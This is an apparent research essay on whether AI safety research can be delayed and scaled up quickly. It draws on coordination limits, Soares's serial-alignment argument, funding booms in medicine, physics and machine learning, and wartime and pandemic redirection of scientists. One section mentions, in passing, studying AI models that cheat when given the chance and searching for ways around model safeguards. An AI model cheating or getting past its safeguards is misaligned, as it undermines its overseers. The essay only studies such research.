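If everyone in a group keeps in touch with everyone else, ten people have 45 links, 100 have 4,950 and 1,000 have 499,500. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each link takes 15 minutes of both people's time. In a group of ten, each person loses a little over two hours a week. The group's total useful hours peak at about 80 people, who each spend about half their time keeping the others informed. With 160 people, each has only 15 minutes a week left, and the whole group does as much useful work as one person working alone.

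A sensible manager would divide 160 people into teams rather than link every pair. A field of 1,000 could form 100 teams of ten, with 4,500 links inside the teams and one between each pair of teams. That makes 9,450 links, about 2% of the number needed to link every pair of people. But most people would then get information second-hand, so two teams may unknowingly run the same experiment. *Episode 62*, a podcast about Brooks's book from the software company Acima Development, notes that communication also takes less time between people with more similar experience, though it always takes some.

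Brooks's law therefore applies to teams that share one task and have a deadline close enough that time spent training newcomers matters. Adding people causes fewer problems in a research field with separate projects and two years to go. The problems grow as the projects come to depend on each other, as they would if a company needed every team's results before it could release a model.

### Amdahl's law and the steps that cannot be shared

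If some steps have to wait for others, there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up the work. Any λ above zero leaves out this limit, because it implies that enough researchers can finish any amount of work in any amount of time. Amdahl's law gives the limit, as it did for AI help, with the sequential steps in place of the work that people still do.

Suppose a problem would take one researcher 100 years, and five of those years are work that can't be divided among people. If the rest divides evenly, n researchers need 5 + 95/n years. Ten researchers need 14.5 years, 100 need just under six, and 1,000 need 5.1, so going from 100 to 1,000 saves only about ten months. A two-year surge couldn't solve the problem with any number of researchers, because the indivisible work alone takes five years.

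The law treats the shareable work as perfectly divisible, so it leaves out duplicated work and meetings. Managers often make the same assumption. Industrial Logic, a software consultancy that applies the law to teams, complains that managers rarely measure whether dividing up a job has made it faster.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that economists' models overlook limits of this kind. He imagines a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity within ten minutes. They could hire every engineer alive and still fail, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. Good enough simulations of the production line would let engineers run many of those tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research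 effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up and recombining their work.

Suppose the tools available in the year of a surge can keep only 300 researchers usefully busy. A surge of 1,000 then achieves no more than a surge of 300, and at λ = 0.5 its output falls from 32% of the steady programme's to 17%. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been a tighter limit than the available tools. If so, the historical data are little help in estimating the ceiling, because fields rarely grew fast enough to reach it.

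The same limits apply to research by AI systems. If research capacity rises a hundredfold because there are 100 times as many AI researchers, then at λ = 0.5 they make only ten times as much progress. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share every experiment log. But copies of one model also share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

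He proposes to measure this directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research task for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Because the time is fixed, the experiment could distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of later discoveries, which is not possible with the historical data. Using safety problems as the task would be especially useful for deciding how long AI developers can wait.

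### Whether alignment research is unusually serial

Soares argues that the part of alignment research that matters most cannot be split among researchers. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he gives an invented example in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in separate pieces that each take one person five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

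In this example, 40 researchers could complete everything in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the short ones. Adding more researchers, even up to 10,000, would not bring the date forward. A surge of 1,000 researchers for two years would not finish any of the long pieces. Soares was arguing mainly against safety researchers whose work also speeds up AI. He says that if advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if the same work completes all 900 years of the shareable research.

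He thinks the long pieces are conceptual. People have to find the right way to think about minds and goals before they can say what a solution would look like. He also thinks that technical fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained on those ideas but not attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a few years of frantic work at the end will not be enough.

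In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish the work in a quarter of the time. A talented newcomer with a real research vision usually takes a new direction. Yudkowsky's programme does not speed up Christiano's, and neither gains much from the next newcomer's. Soares thought that assistants and good support might make a researcher leading such a programme about twice as fast. He had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to combine their efforts, without success.

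His observation fits a small group of theorists whom he knew well, and he did not claim to have measured it. It also leaves out an advantage of working separately. If each of ten unrelated approaches has a 2% chance of succeeding within five years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. With 100 approaches, it is 87%. Adding researchers who work separately can therefore still help the field a great deal, as long as somebody recognises the approach that works.

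Soares answers that every approach may need decades. If each takes 30 years, 100 people starting today finish no sooner than one. He accepts that some approaches will be quicker than others, but expects this to help only a little. How much it helps depends on how much they vary. Suppose each takes anywhere from 10 to 50 years, with every length equally likely. One researcher finishes after 30 years on average. With seven researchers on independent approaches, the quickest finishes after 15 years on average, and with 39, after 11. Adding researchers helps a lot in this case, but it can't bring the time below ten years, so they have to start at least ten years before anyone needs the answer.

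Another reader of the 2022 note objected that its examples all come from mathematics and theory, while engineers routinely work in parallel and have made rapid progress in wartime. Someone else replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to solve it. On this view, large numbers of engineers will be useful only after somebody has found the right framework.

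Another reader questioned whether people need a complete theory. A "craft" of alignment, meaning methods that work in practice without a full explanation, might be good enough for AI about as capable as people. Those systems could then help to align slightly more capable ones, and so on, as long as the methods stayed ahead of the AI. Much of the dispute is about whether practical methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next. If they do, researchers can improve them through many separate experiments. If they stop working at some level of ability, as Soares expects, the field will need the theory and will have too little time to find it.

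Soares wrote before AI systems could produce new mathematics in the quantities OpenAI released in October 2026. His 25 years assume that humans do the thinking. An AI that did the same conceptual work ten times as fast would need two and a half years, and no number of added human researchers could match that. So AI that can find good new concepts could ease the serial limit by thinking faster, even if running more copies did little.

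### How far safety experiments can run side by side

Soares himself expects work based on observing AI systems to divide up well among many researchers. A hundred people can study how a hundred models behave when given a chance to cheat, and no one has to wait for anyone else. Researchers can also work in parallel when they search for ways around a model's safeguards or repeat one experiment on models from different companies.

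Other empirical work is more sequential than it looks. A commenter on his 2022 note gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers first had to find a good way to interpret transformers, and until then a thousand people applying a poor method would have learned little. Experiments also take time because, as Trammell points out, a training run consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More computers allow more runs at once, but each run takes as long as before. If a team needs three months to train a model, test it and decide what to try next, it can do only eight rounds in two years, whatever its budget.

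The number of rounds a safety method needs therefore matters as much as the number of researcher-years, and nobody has good figures for either. Alignment also has no agreed measure of progress comparable to chip density, so nobody can yet estimate λ for safety research as economists have tried to do for other fields.

One commenter objected to putting the serial work first because researchers may not know which problems will take longest until they have results from shorter ones. Varied early experiments could show that a supposedly deep question does not matter, or reveal one nobody had thought of. This is a reason to start some of the shareable work early too, even though a larger field could do it later.

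Taken literally, Soares's example implies that even someone who believes alignment is unusually serial could accept postponing nine-tenths of the work. Four people have to start 25 years before the deadline, but the other 900 researcher-years could wait until the last five years, when 180 people could do them.

But the four would have to be the right people working on the right problems. Soares thinks it more realistic to assume that only a tenth of researchers do the shareable work correctly, and only half the time, in which case it would take 1,800 people ten years. If the same rates applied to the long pieces, they would take 40 people 50 years.

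## What happened when research fields were expanded with money

Hanson's comparison requires 10,000 researchers for a year, and Soares's requires 180 for the last five years. Someone would have to hire and train them first, and doing that quickly costs more. The cheapest recruits already want to join, so to hire more people in the same year, an employer has to search more widely and offer more pay.

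A simple way to represent this is to assume that each year's hiring cost rises with the square of the number hired. Let N be the number of people to add, T the years available and c a constant that sets how expensive hiring is. Hiring evenly means adding N/T people a year, at a yearly cost of (c/2) × (N/T)², so

total hiring cost = T × (c/2) × (N/T)² = cN² / (2T)

Halving the time doubles the cost. The table shows what it would cost to expand a field from 100 people to 1,000 if c is $2,000. The amounts are invented and do not include salaries.

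| Time taken | Hired each year | Total hiring cost | Cost per recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90 | $81 million | $90,000 |
| 5 years | 180 | $162 million | $180,000 |
| 2 years | 450 | $405 million | $450,000 |

By this rule, recruiting a field in two years costs ten times as much as recruiting it in 20, while 20 years of interest at 5% multiplies the money by only 2.65. But the square is an assumption, and if each recruit cost the same however many the employer hired, recruiting faster would cost no more.

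The need to train newcomers also limits how fast a field can grow. If a fifth of researchers each train two newcomers a year, the field grows by 0.2 × 2, or 40%, a year and takes about seven years to grow tenfold. This assumes that nobody leaves and that a fifth of the newcomers can start training others after a year. If newcomers need three years in the field before they can train others, growing tenfold takes about 11 years.

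Funders can loosen this limit by paying more researchers to teach. If two-fifths of researchers taught, the field could grow tenfold in about four years, but those teaching would have less time for research. At 40% growth a year, a field would become only 2.7 times as large over the three years of field-building in the start-by example.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, or roughly 15% growth a year. Universities expanded their medical centres and hired many young researchers, often in jobs that depended on winning further grants.

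In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found that the doubling had produced no dramatic increase in high-quality research. They thought it had made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers, and the trouble began as soon as the growth stopped.

A hypothetical agency shows why. It starts with enough money for 100 four-year grants at a time, so 25 end each year and it can award 25 new ones. Its budget then grows by 15% a year for five years and stays level after that. Meanwhile, applications double.

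| Year | Grants the budget can support | New grants | Applications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| Last year of growth | 201 | 66 | 200 | 33% |
| Next year | 201 | 42 | 200 | 21% |

The number of new grants falls by more than a third in a year without any budget cut. While the budget was growing, the agency could fund new grants with the yearly increase and the money freed by expiring grants. Once growth stops, it has only the money from expiring grants, and most of its budget is already committed. The success rate ends up lower than before the growth, even though the budget has doubled.

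The real NIH went through something similar. About three in ten applications for research grants succeeded in 2003, but only about one in five did by 2006. Someone who started a PhD during the boom would have looked for a first grant after it ended, competing with scientists who already had a record of results.

Doubling the NIH budget left the US with more laboratories and many more trained biomedical scientists. Medical research can take decades to help patients, so a review a few years later could have missed some of the benefit. But the NIH could have avoided much of the harm to young scientists by slowing its growth gradually, or by saving some of the money for later years. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is growing much faster than the NIH budget did, so the organisations it funds would face a worse version of this problem if the growth stopped suddenly.

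### How much of the money goes into higher pay

A bigger research budget may also buy less research than it seems to, because some of the money just pays the same people more. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, studied this with US wage data. Most research spending goes on salaries, and Goolsbee argues that the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so extra government spending bids up their wages.

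Goolsbee found large effects on the pay of specialists in defence-related work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Postrel reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30–50% too high. If so, a programme that appears to add $100 million worth of research adds about $67–77 million worth.

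The size of this loss depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is e, and all the money goes on pay, then

number of researchers grows as (spending)^(e / (1 + e))

The table shows what happens when spending doubles. The last column also uses a returns exponent (λ) of 0.5, because the added researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

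| Elasticity | Increase in pay | Increase in researchers | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% | 12% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 19% |
| 3 | 19% | 68% | 30% |

With an elasticity of 1, doubling the budget raises output by only a fifth. The elasticity should be higher over a decade than over a year, because good pay attracts students and students take years to train. This helps a funder who raises spending early and gradually, but only if universities can take more students. Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that US policy had subsidised the demand for scientists without checking whether universities could increase the supply.

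Goolsbee also thought that public spending crowds out private research. If the government drives up the pay of electrical engineers, computer makers have to pay more too, and can afford fewer of them. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) disputes this. It cites a study in which each extra dollar in the stock of public research led firms to spend another 27 cents on their own research, because they could build on what public research had discovered.

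Both findings can be true, because firms could spend 27 cents more and still do no more research if their engineers had become more expensive. Firms also take years to use public discoveries, whereas pay can rise at once. A late surge in funding would therefore raise pay by the full amount, but might end before the later benefits arrived.

AI safety might avoid some of this because it is small. The US government funded so much of physicists' work that its spending could raise pay across the profession. A safety organisation that hires 50 machine-learning engineers hardly affects pay when AI companies employ many thousands. But few people can lead a safety research programme, and if several funders compete for them, most of the extra money may go to their salaries.

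### American physics after the Second World War

Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, describes a much faster expansion than the NIH's. In the 1930s, the number of physics PhDs that US universities awarded each year was growing at a rate that would double it in 18 years. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years. At that rate, it grew about 50% a year and increased elevenfold over the six years.

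Some of this was a recovery from the war, as more than two million veterans entered higher education. Universities also opened new physics programmes, so the number awarding physics PhDs rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970. The armed forces provided 96% of the funding for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to Kaiser (2020) in *Cold War Classroom*.

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 was a warning sign that brought in even more money. Physicists used the public alarm to argue for training more scientists, often repeating a claim that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958. In its first four years, the act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, which raised the country's capacity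 to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by about 70%.

The claim was wrong. It came from a report by Nicholas DeWitt, who had warned that the two countries' degrees were hard to compare and that many Soviet students took correspondence courses. The ratio also held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, leaving out science and mathematics. By DeWitt's figures, the United States led two to one in physics.

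In 1958 Congress paid for more physicists because it believed in a shortage that did not exist. This case supports Hanson's view that funding can increase quickly once people accept a warning sign, but it also shows how badly they can misread one. Funders who wait for a warning have little time to check whether they are responding to the right problem.

#### Too many papers to read

The new physicists wrote far more than their colleagues could keep up with. The *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editorial staff grew from four people to 30. The editor, Samuel Goudsmit, complained in 1962 that the bulk overwhelmed subscribers, who looked only at the few articles in their own narrow field. He once advised readers to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away.

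Physicists argued for two decades about whether to split the journal. Many feared that splitting it would break up the subject, and the American Physical Society resisted at first. The editors divided it into four journals in 1970, just as submissions stopped growing. Before the war, departments expected doctoral students to know the whole of physics, but within a few years of the war's end hardly any still did.

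Specialisation can also let researchers study one kind of problem in more depth, but it is riskier in a field that has not yet agreed on its central problem. If AI safety grew as fast as postwar physics, hundreds of people might become experts in particular methods while very few could judge whether those methods together provided a solution.

#### The collapse

The growth ended when the reasons for funding it disappeared. Pentagon auditors questioned whether basic research was worth the cost, students protested against military work on campus, and the government stopped exempting graduate students from the draft. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy led to further cuts. Physics PhDs peaked in 1971 and fell by 47% by 1980, compared with a fall of 8% across all subjects.

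Jobs disappeared even faster. According to the optics society Optica, nearly 1,000 applicants competed for 253 advertised jobs at the American Physical Society's annual meeting in 1968. Kaiser reports that three years later, 1,053 physicists registered for 53 jobs.

Economists usually explain such swings this way: a shortage raises pay, high pay attracts students, and when they all finish several years later, there are too many of them. Kaiser thinks this leaves out the role of hype and compares the episode to a speculative bubble. Whichever account is better, nobody has been able to forecast the demand for scientists accurately, as an expert panel of the US National Research Council later admitted.

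A second boom followed within 20 years. In 1986 officials at the National Science Foundation began to warn of a shortage of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. They had calculated the supply but not the demand. Enrolments rose again, the Cold War ended, and by 2002 the number of physics PhDs had fallen 26% from its new peak.

Some of the investment lasted. In 1980 the United States was still training at least 800 physicists a year, and it had nearly three times as many departments able to do so as in 1950. Many physicists who couldn't find jobs in physics presumably used their skills elsewhere. But students who remember a collapse may be harder to recruit next time. A two-year surge in AI safety would also have a known end date, so talented people would want to know what they would do afterwards before they gave up another career.

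### Machine learning since 2012

Machine learning grew more slowly than postwar physics but has kept growing for longer. About 600 people attended the first NeurIPS, now the largest machine-learning conference, in 1987. Attendance had reached only 1,452 by 2011, according to NeurIPS, which is growth of less than 4% a year. In 2012 a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to invest heavily. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, put attendance in 2026 at about 35,000, which is 24 times the 2011 figure, or growth of about 24% a year for 15 years.

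Machine learning's results over that time show that a research field can expand enormously and still make rapid progress. Much more powerful computers contributed to that progress. Machine learning also had advantages that AI safety mostly lacks. Researchers could measure whether a new method worked, companies could sell the results, and many programmers, statisticians and physicists already had most of the skills the field needed.

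Judging the research has become harder. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to the main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. If the number of reviewers grew at the same rate, reviewers from 2020 would make up at most 44% of the 2025 pool.

The chairs say this kind of growth makes decisions less reliable. They had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves. Area chairs weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, and many of the recruits were doing the job for the first time. Some topics were so new that few people were qualified to review them. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then criticised the same papers in private.

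Growth also gave people more opportunities to cheat. After evidence emerged of fake reviewer accounts and of groups who arranged to review each other's papers, the chairs relied less on reviewers' own choices of papers and more on automatic matching, although they thought this probably introduced other errors. They also rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

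The chairs still think the accepted papers met the standard of earlier years. They accepted 24.5% of submissions, about the usual share, but that doesn't show that quality was steady. If the average submission became worse, accepting the same share would mean accepting weaker papers.

Reviewers remained scarce in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from lists of its best past reviewers, to assess 477 workshop proposals, and only 353 agreed. In June NeurIPS required people to write most of the text of their position papers themselves, because AI-written papers could overwhelm peer review. AI can now increase the number of papers much faster than a conference can find reviewers. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes one response, a trial in which area chairs summarise the reviews before authors reply, so that authors know which criticisms matter.

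Bad reviewing could do more damage in AI safety than in machine learning. If a machine learning conference accepts a method that doesn't improve performance, other researchers soon find out when they try it. But developers who accept a flawed argument that a powerful AI is safe may not find out until the AI causes harm.

### What small fields did before the money came

The NIH, physics and machine learning were already large when their booms began. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Muehlhauser studied the beginnings of much smaller fields. He worked for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and chose cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in 2016. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses and research centres, often work.

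#### Bioethics

Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. In the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants and several scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. A few theologians and philosophers began to work on them full-time. Foundations and other early funders spent perhaps $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

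When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready to give it. In 1972, none of the 94 US medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did, and most used the bioethicists' textbooks because doctors had not written any.

This is a good example of what Ord means by early leverage. A small group did enough work in advance to shape how a much larger profession thought about the subject. But Muehlhauser thinks the funders were lucky, and people still disagree about whether the change was for the better. The bioethicists also mainly needed to develop arguments and persuade people, and money might not have worked so well if they had needed to solve a hard technical problem.

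#### Law and economics

The economic study of law began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, decades before large foundations paid for centres at other leading law schools. Good results were easy to find early on. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, compared finding them to "knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat". One organiser, Henry Manne, ran courses that taught economics to law professors and judges, and 40% of federal judges had taken one by 1990.

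From 1985 to 1989, foundations gave at least $4.45 million to spread the approach. By then they could choose among people with a record of research, and students had textbooks and teachers to learn from. Other parts of the conservative legal movement had money but lacked clear direction. Their first law firms each covered a region instead of an issue, and depended on local businesses that dropped their principles when keeping them became expensive. A critical report in 1980 persuaded many donors to change their strategy, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to better organisations.

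#### Fields that stayed small

Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that hardly grew: cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Supporters of both sought publicity before doing much technical work and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to keep them out.

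When the US government wrote the National Nanotechnology Initiative into law in 2003, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field. The money went to chemistry and materials science that seemed more practical. Something similar could happen in AI safety if a lot of money arrived while the field's central problems were still hard to see. Established researchers could then use the field's name for work they already wanted to do.

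Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether hostility held these fields back. Scientists may have judged the basic claims implausible, in which case more courtesy would not have helped much. His accounts of every field except bioethics are quick impressions, and he could not measure how any of the fields would have developed without the donations.

### What the cases share

Money increased the number of researchers faster than the number of people who could guide them or judge their work. Editors in physics and reviewers in machine learning struggled to keep up. The NIH funding boom produced more scientists than later budgets could support. In bioethics and in law and economics, by contrast, a small group had worked out what to teach before most of the newcomers arrived.

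Going from 100 people to 1,000 in two years would require growth of more than 200% a year, and none of the expansions came close to that rate.

| Case | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, 1998–2003 | Budget | 15% |
| Machine learning, 2011–2026 | Attendance at NeurIPS | 24% |
| US physics, 1945–1951 | PhDs awarded each year | 50% |

A small field can grow by a larger percentage than a big one because it needs only a few hundred recruits. So these rates do not rule out such a surge, but these cases are not evidence that one would work. The closest precedents are wartime and pandemic projects, which mostly redirected scientists who were already trained.

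The cases also have no control group, so we cannot know what would have happened if, for example, the NIH's budget had doubled at half the speed. Historians and economists have more reason to write about a collapse than about steady growth, and Muehlhauser picked fields for their resemblance to AI risk research and the quality of the sources on them. Kaiser's account of other countries is the closest thing to a comparison. Sputnik caused no extra burst of physics training in Britain, and in Canada physics grew more slowly than other subjects in the decade after Sputnik. But Kaiser does not compare what each country's physicists later discovered, so we cannot tell whether the American boom was worth its cost.

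A private funder could avoid the part of the harm that came from how governments paid for research. Congress sets the NIH's budget every year, so universities could not know when the growth would stop. A foundation with large savings could promise ten years of support at the start, which would make recruiting easier and prevent a sudden collapse. Savings would not solve the shortage of people who can train and judge newcomers, because those people have to gain their experience before the surge begins.

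## What happened when scientists were redirected in an emergency

A government that suddenly needed 1,000 more safety researchers could recruit scientists from neighbouring fields instead of training new ones. These scientists would already have doctorates, equipment and years of practice, so the limits that held back the peacetime expansions of physics and medical research, such as the time it takes to teach a newcomer, would matter much less. Very large numbers of scientists switched to new problems within months during the Second World War and the COVID-19 pandemic, and these two cases are the best evidence that people can safely postpone research on a danger.

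### The wartime research office

In June 1940 a group of leading American scientists feared that their country would soon be at war without modern weapons. The engineer Vannevar Bush proposed to President Roosevelt a committee to apply science to military problems, and Roosevelt approved it the same month. A year later the committee became part of a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the agency worked.

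The committee started with eight people. At its peak OSRD had a staff of 1,500, and it paid for research by tens of thousands of scientists around the country. Its budget rose 23-fold in two years, from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. The main radar laboratory, at MIT, opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people.

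Hanson's picture of 10,000 researchers working on a problem for one year is therefore not absurd, if enough people already have the right skills. The scientists redirected during the Second World War also got results. Radar barely featured in American military strategy at the start of the war, but by 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of it.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-known part of the effort began inside OSRD, which studied nuclear fission until the army took over the work in 1943. Szilard had warned about atomic bombs for years, but the government moved quickly once Roosevelt was convinced.

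| Date | Step | Years before the first test |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | German chemists discover fission | 6.6 |
| June 1940 | Bush's committee takes over a small uranium programme | 5.1 |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Bush to proceed | 3.8 |
| December 1942 | Physicists in Chicago produce a controlled chain reaction | 2.6 |
| May 1943 | OSRD hands its fission research to the army | 2.2 |
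| June 1944 | The project's workforce peaks | 1.1 |
| July 1945 | First atomic test | 0 |

The project produced a working bomb less than four years after Roosevelt's decision. But many of its supporters had wanted a bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, and the National Park Service chronology shows that Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test. The project finished too late to guard against that danger. This did no harm, because the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, but nobody in Washington could be sure of that in 1941.

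Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's own personnel report to show how fast it grew. In 1942 the project was mostly theory, and by June 1944 it had 125,310 employees. Most of them built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most, under 2% of the total.

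By the end of 1946, the Manhattan Project had hired about 610,000 people, and more than 560,000 of them had left. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, averaged 20% a month. A building site can cope with that, but a research group that lost a fifth of its members every month would get little done. The project's total growth is therefore poor evidence of how fast research can grow. The Office of Scientific Research and Development's figures for physicists and the radar laboratory are better.

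The project's managers also saved time by working in parallel on steps that people would normally do in order. In May 1942 there were five possible ways to make material for a bomb. Nobody knew which would work, so the scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five. Researchers had dropped one method by the spring of 1943 and another soon afterwards. If each method had taken a year to try, testing them one after another could have taken five years.

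This partly answers Soares, who thinks the most important alignment research consists of long pieces that money cannot shorten. Some steps are done in sequence only to avoid paying for failures, and a rich enough funder can start them all together and accept the waste. But the physicists already had a list of five methods, each based on physics they understood. A funder cannot run the options in parallel if researchers must first work out what they are.

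### Why the wartime effort worked

OSRD mostly applied existing science. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, said that the time for basic research was before a crisis, and that once the war had begun, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Scientists knew most of the basic physics of radar before the war. In 1940 Britain gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that made a new generation of radar possible.

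OSRD's work on penicillin is close to a controlled comparison, because OSRD backed two approaches to making the same drug. One was to grow the mould that produces penicillin, which scientists already knew how to do on a small scale. In 1942 American firms made 40 million units a month, enough for about 40 patients. In June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion, enough for about 650,000. The other was to synthesise the drug. Nobody knew the molecule's structure, and the wartime programme failed, although some scientists had promised results within months. It still helped chemists develop related drugs in the 1950s.

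Malaria research had a similar result. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but the drug that protected the troops was atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. Researchers established that it was safe and effective. Chloroquine, the best new drug from the programme, came too late for the war.

Gross and Sampat also give organisational reasons for OSRD's success. Bush had the president's trust, an almost unlimited budget and very few rules. His staff could review a project within a week, and researchers usually started work before anyone had signed a contract. Military officers explained what they needed and tested the results in the field. Nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in the armed forces, so they were willing to drop their own work. Companies were harder to persuade. Several refused the first contracts because the government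 would have controlled their patents, and OSRD had to rewrite the terms.

Gross and Sampat warn that some of this evidence comes from people who ran the programme and had policies to promote, and they are cautious about copying the programme. LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (2023) notes that people have asked for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, climate change and COVID-19 vaccines. Gross and Sampat think that model suits a single technical goal with one customer, the government. Climate research has to serve millions of users with different needs, many of whom have expensive equipment they would rather keep, and powerful interests oppose some of the solutions. For an acute crisis that raises many research problems at once, Gross and Sampat think OSRD as a whole is a better model.

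### How many scientists moved to COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic redirected even more scientists. In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) counted 720,801 authors of COVID-19 papers by 1 August 2021, more than 7% of everyone who had published anything since the start of 2020. In 2020 alone, 245,222 people published on the disease, whereas HIV/AIDS research never gained more than 17,968 new authors in a year.

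Scientists who wrote about COVID-19 came from all 174 areas of science in the study, including ornithology and architecture. For 28% of them, the COVID-19 work was mainly in an area outside the three in which they had published most. An expert on solar cells, for example, wrote about how the disease spread among healthcare workers. Almost one in five of the most influential scientists in their areas wrote about COVID-19.

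These figures overstate the surge, because someone who wrote one letter to a journal counts as much as someone who worked on the virus full time. Only 54% of the publications were ordinary research articles. Still, if one in 50 authors changed subject completely, that would be more than 14,000 people in 19 months.

### What researchers lose when they change subject

Moving scientists is only useful if they do good work in the new field. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their earlier work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had. This pivot penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19.

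A paper counts as a hit here if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. For papers from 2020, about 7.4% of those closest to the authors' earlier work were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. By that measure, it takes about ten researchers from distant fields to match three who stay close to what they know. The comparison is imperfect, since readers may cite a newcomer less because they do not know the name, and a less original paper may still be what people need in an emergency.

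Researchers who change subject early, before they have any reputation to lose, have trouble too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are less likely to get in. A reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of this disadvantage. Those who did enrol were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. If the same is true of AI safety, a surge would go better with some established safety researchers to judge which newcomers are likely to be good at the work.

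Funders can also find it expensive to persuade scientists to change topics at all. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied NIH grants set aside for particular topics. He used scientists' choices of which competitions to enter to infer how much they value staying close to their own subject. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that changing a scientist's work by 30% costs about $4 million, more than the NIH's common grants provide. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a fairly small change required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

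Similarity to their earlier work mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply for grants. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. Scientists who won the grants changed direction, but the effect faded after four to five years, which would be long enough for a two-year surge.

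Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants were more productive, which may more than outweigh the extra cost. His cost estimates apply to biomedical researchers in normal times, and they cover a laboratory's research as well as the trouble of changing direction. At $4 million each, redirecting the 245,222 people who first published on COVID-19 in 2020 would have cost nearly a trillion dollars. They were paid nothing close to that, and moved because the problem was urgent and had everyone's attention. This supports Hanson, because it suggests that a clear enough emergency can redirect more scientists than a funder could afford to redirect in advance.

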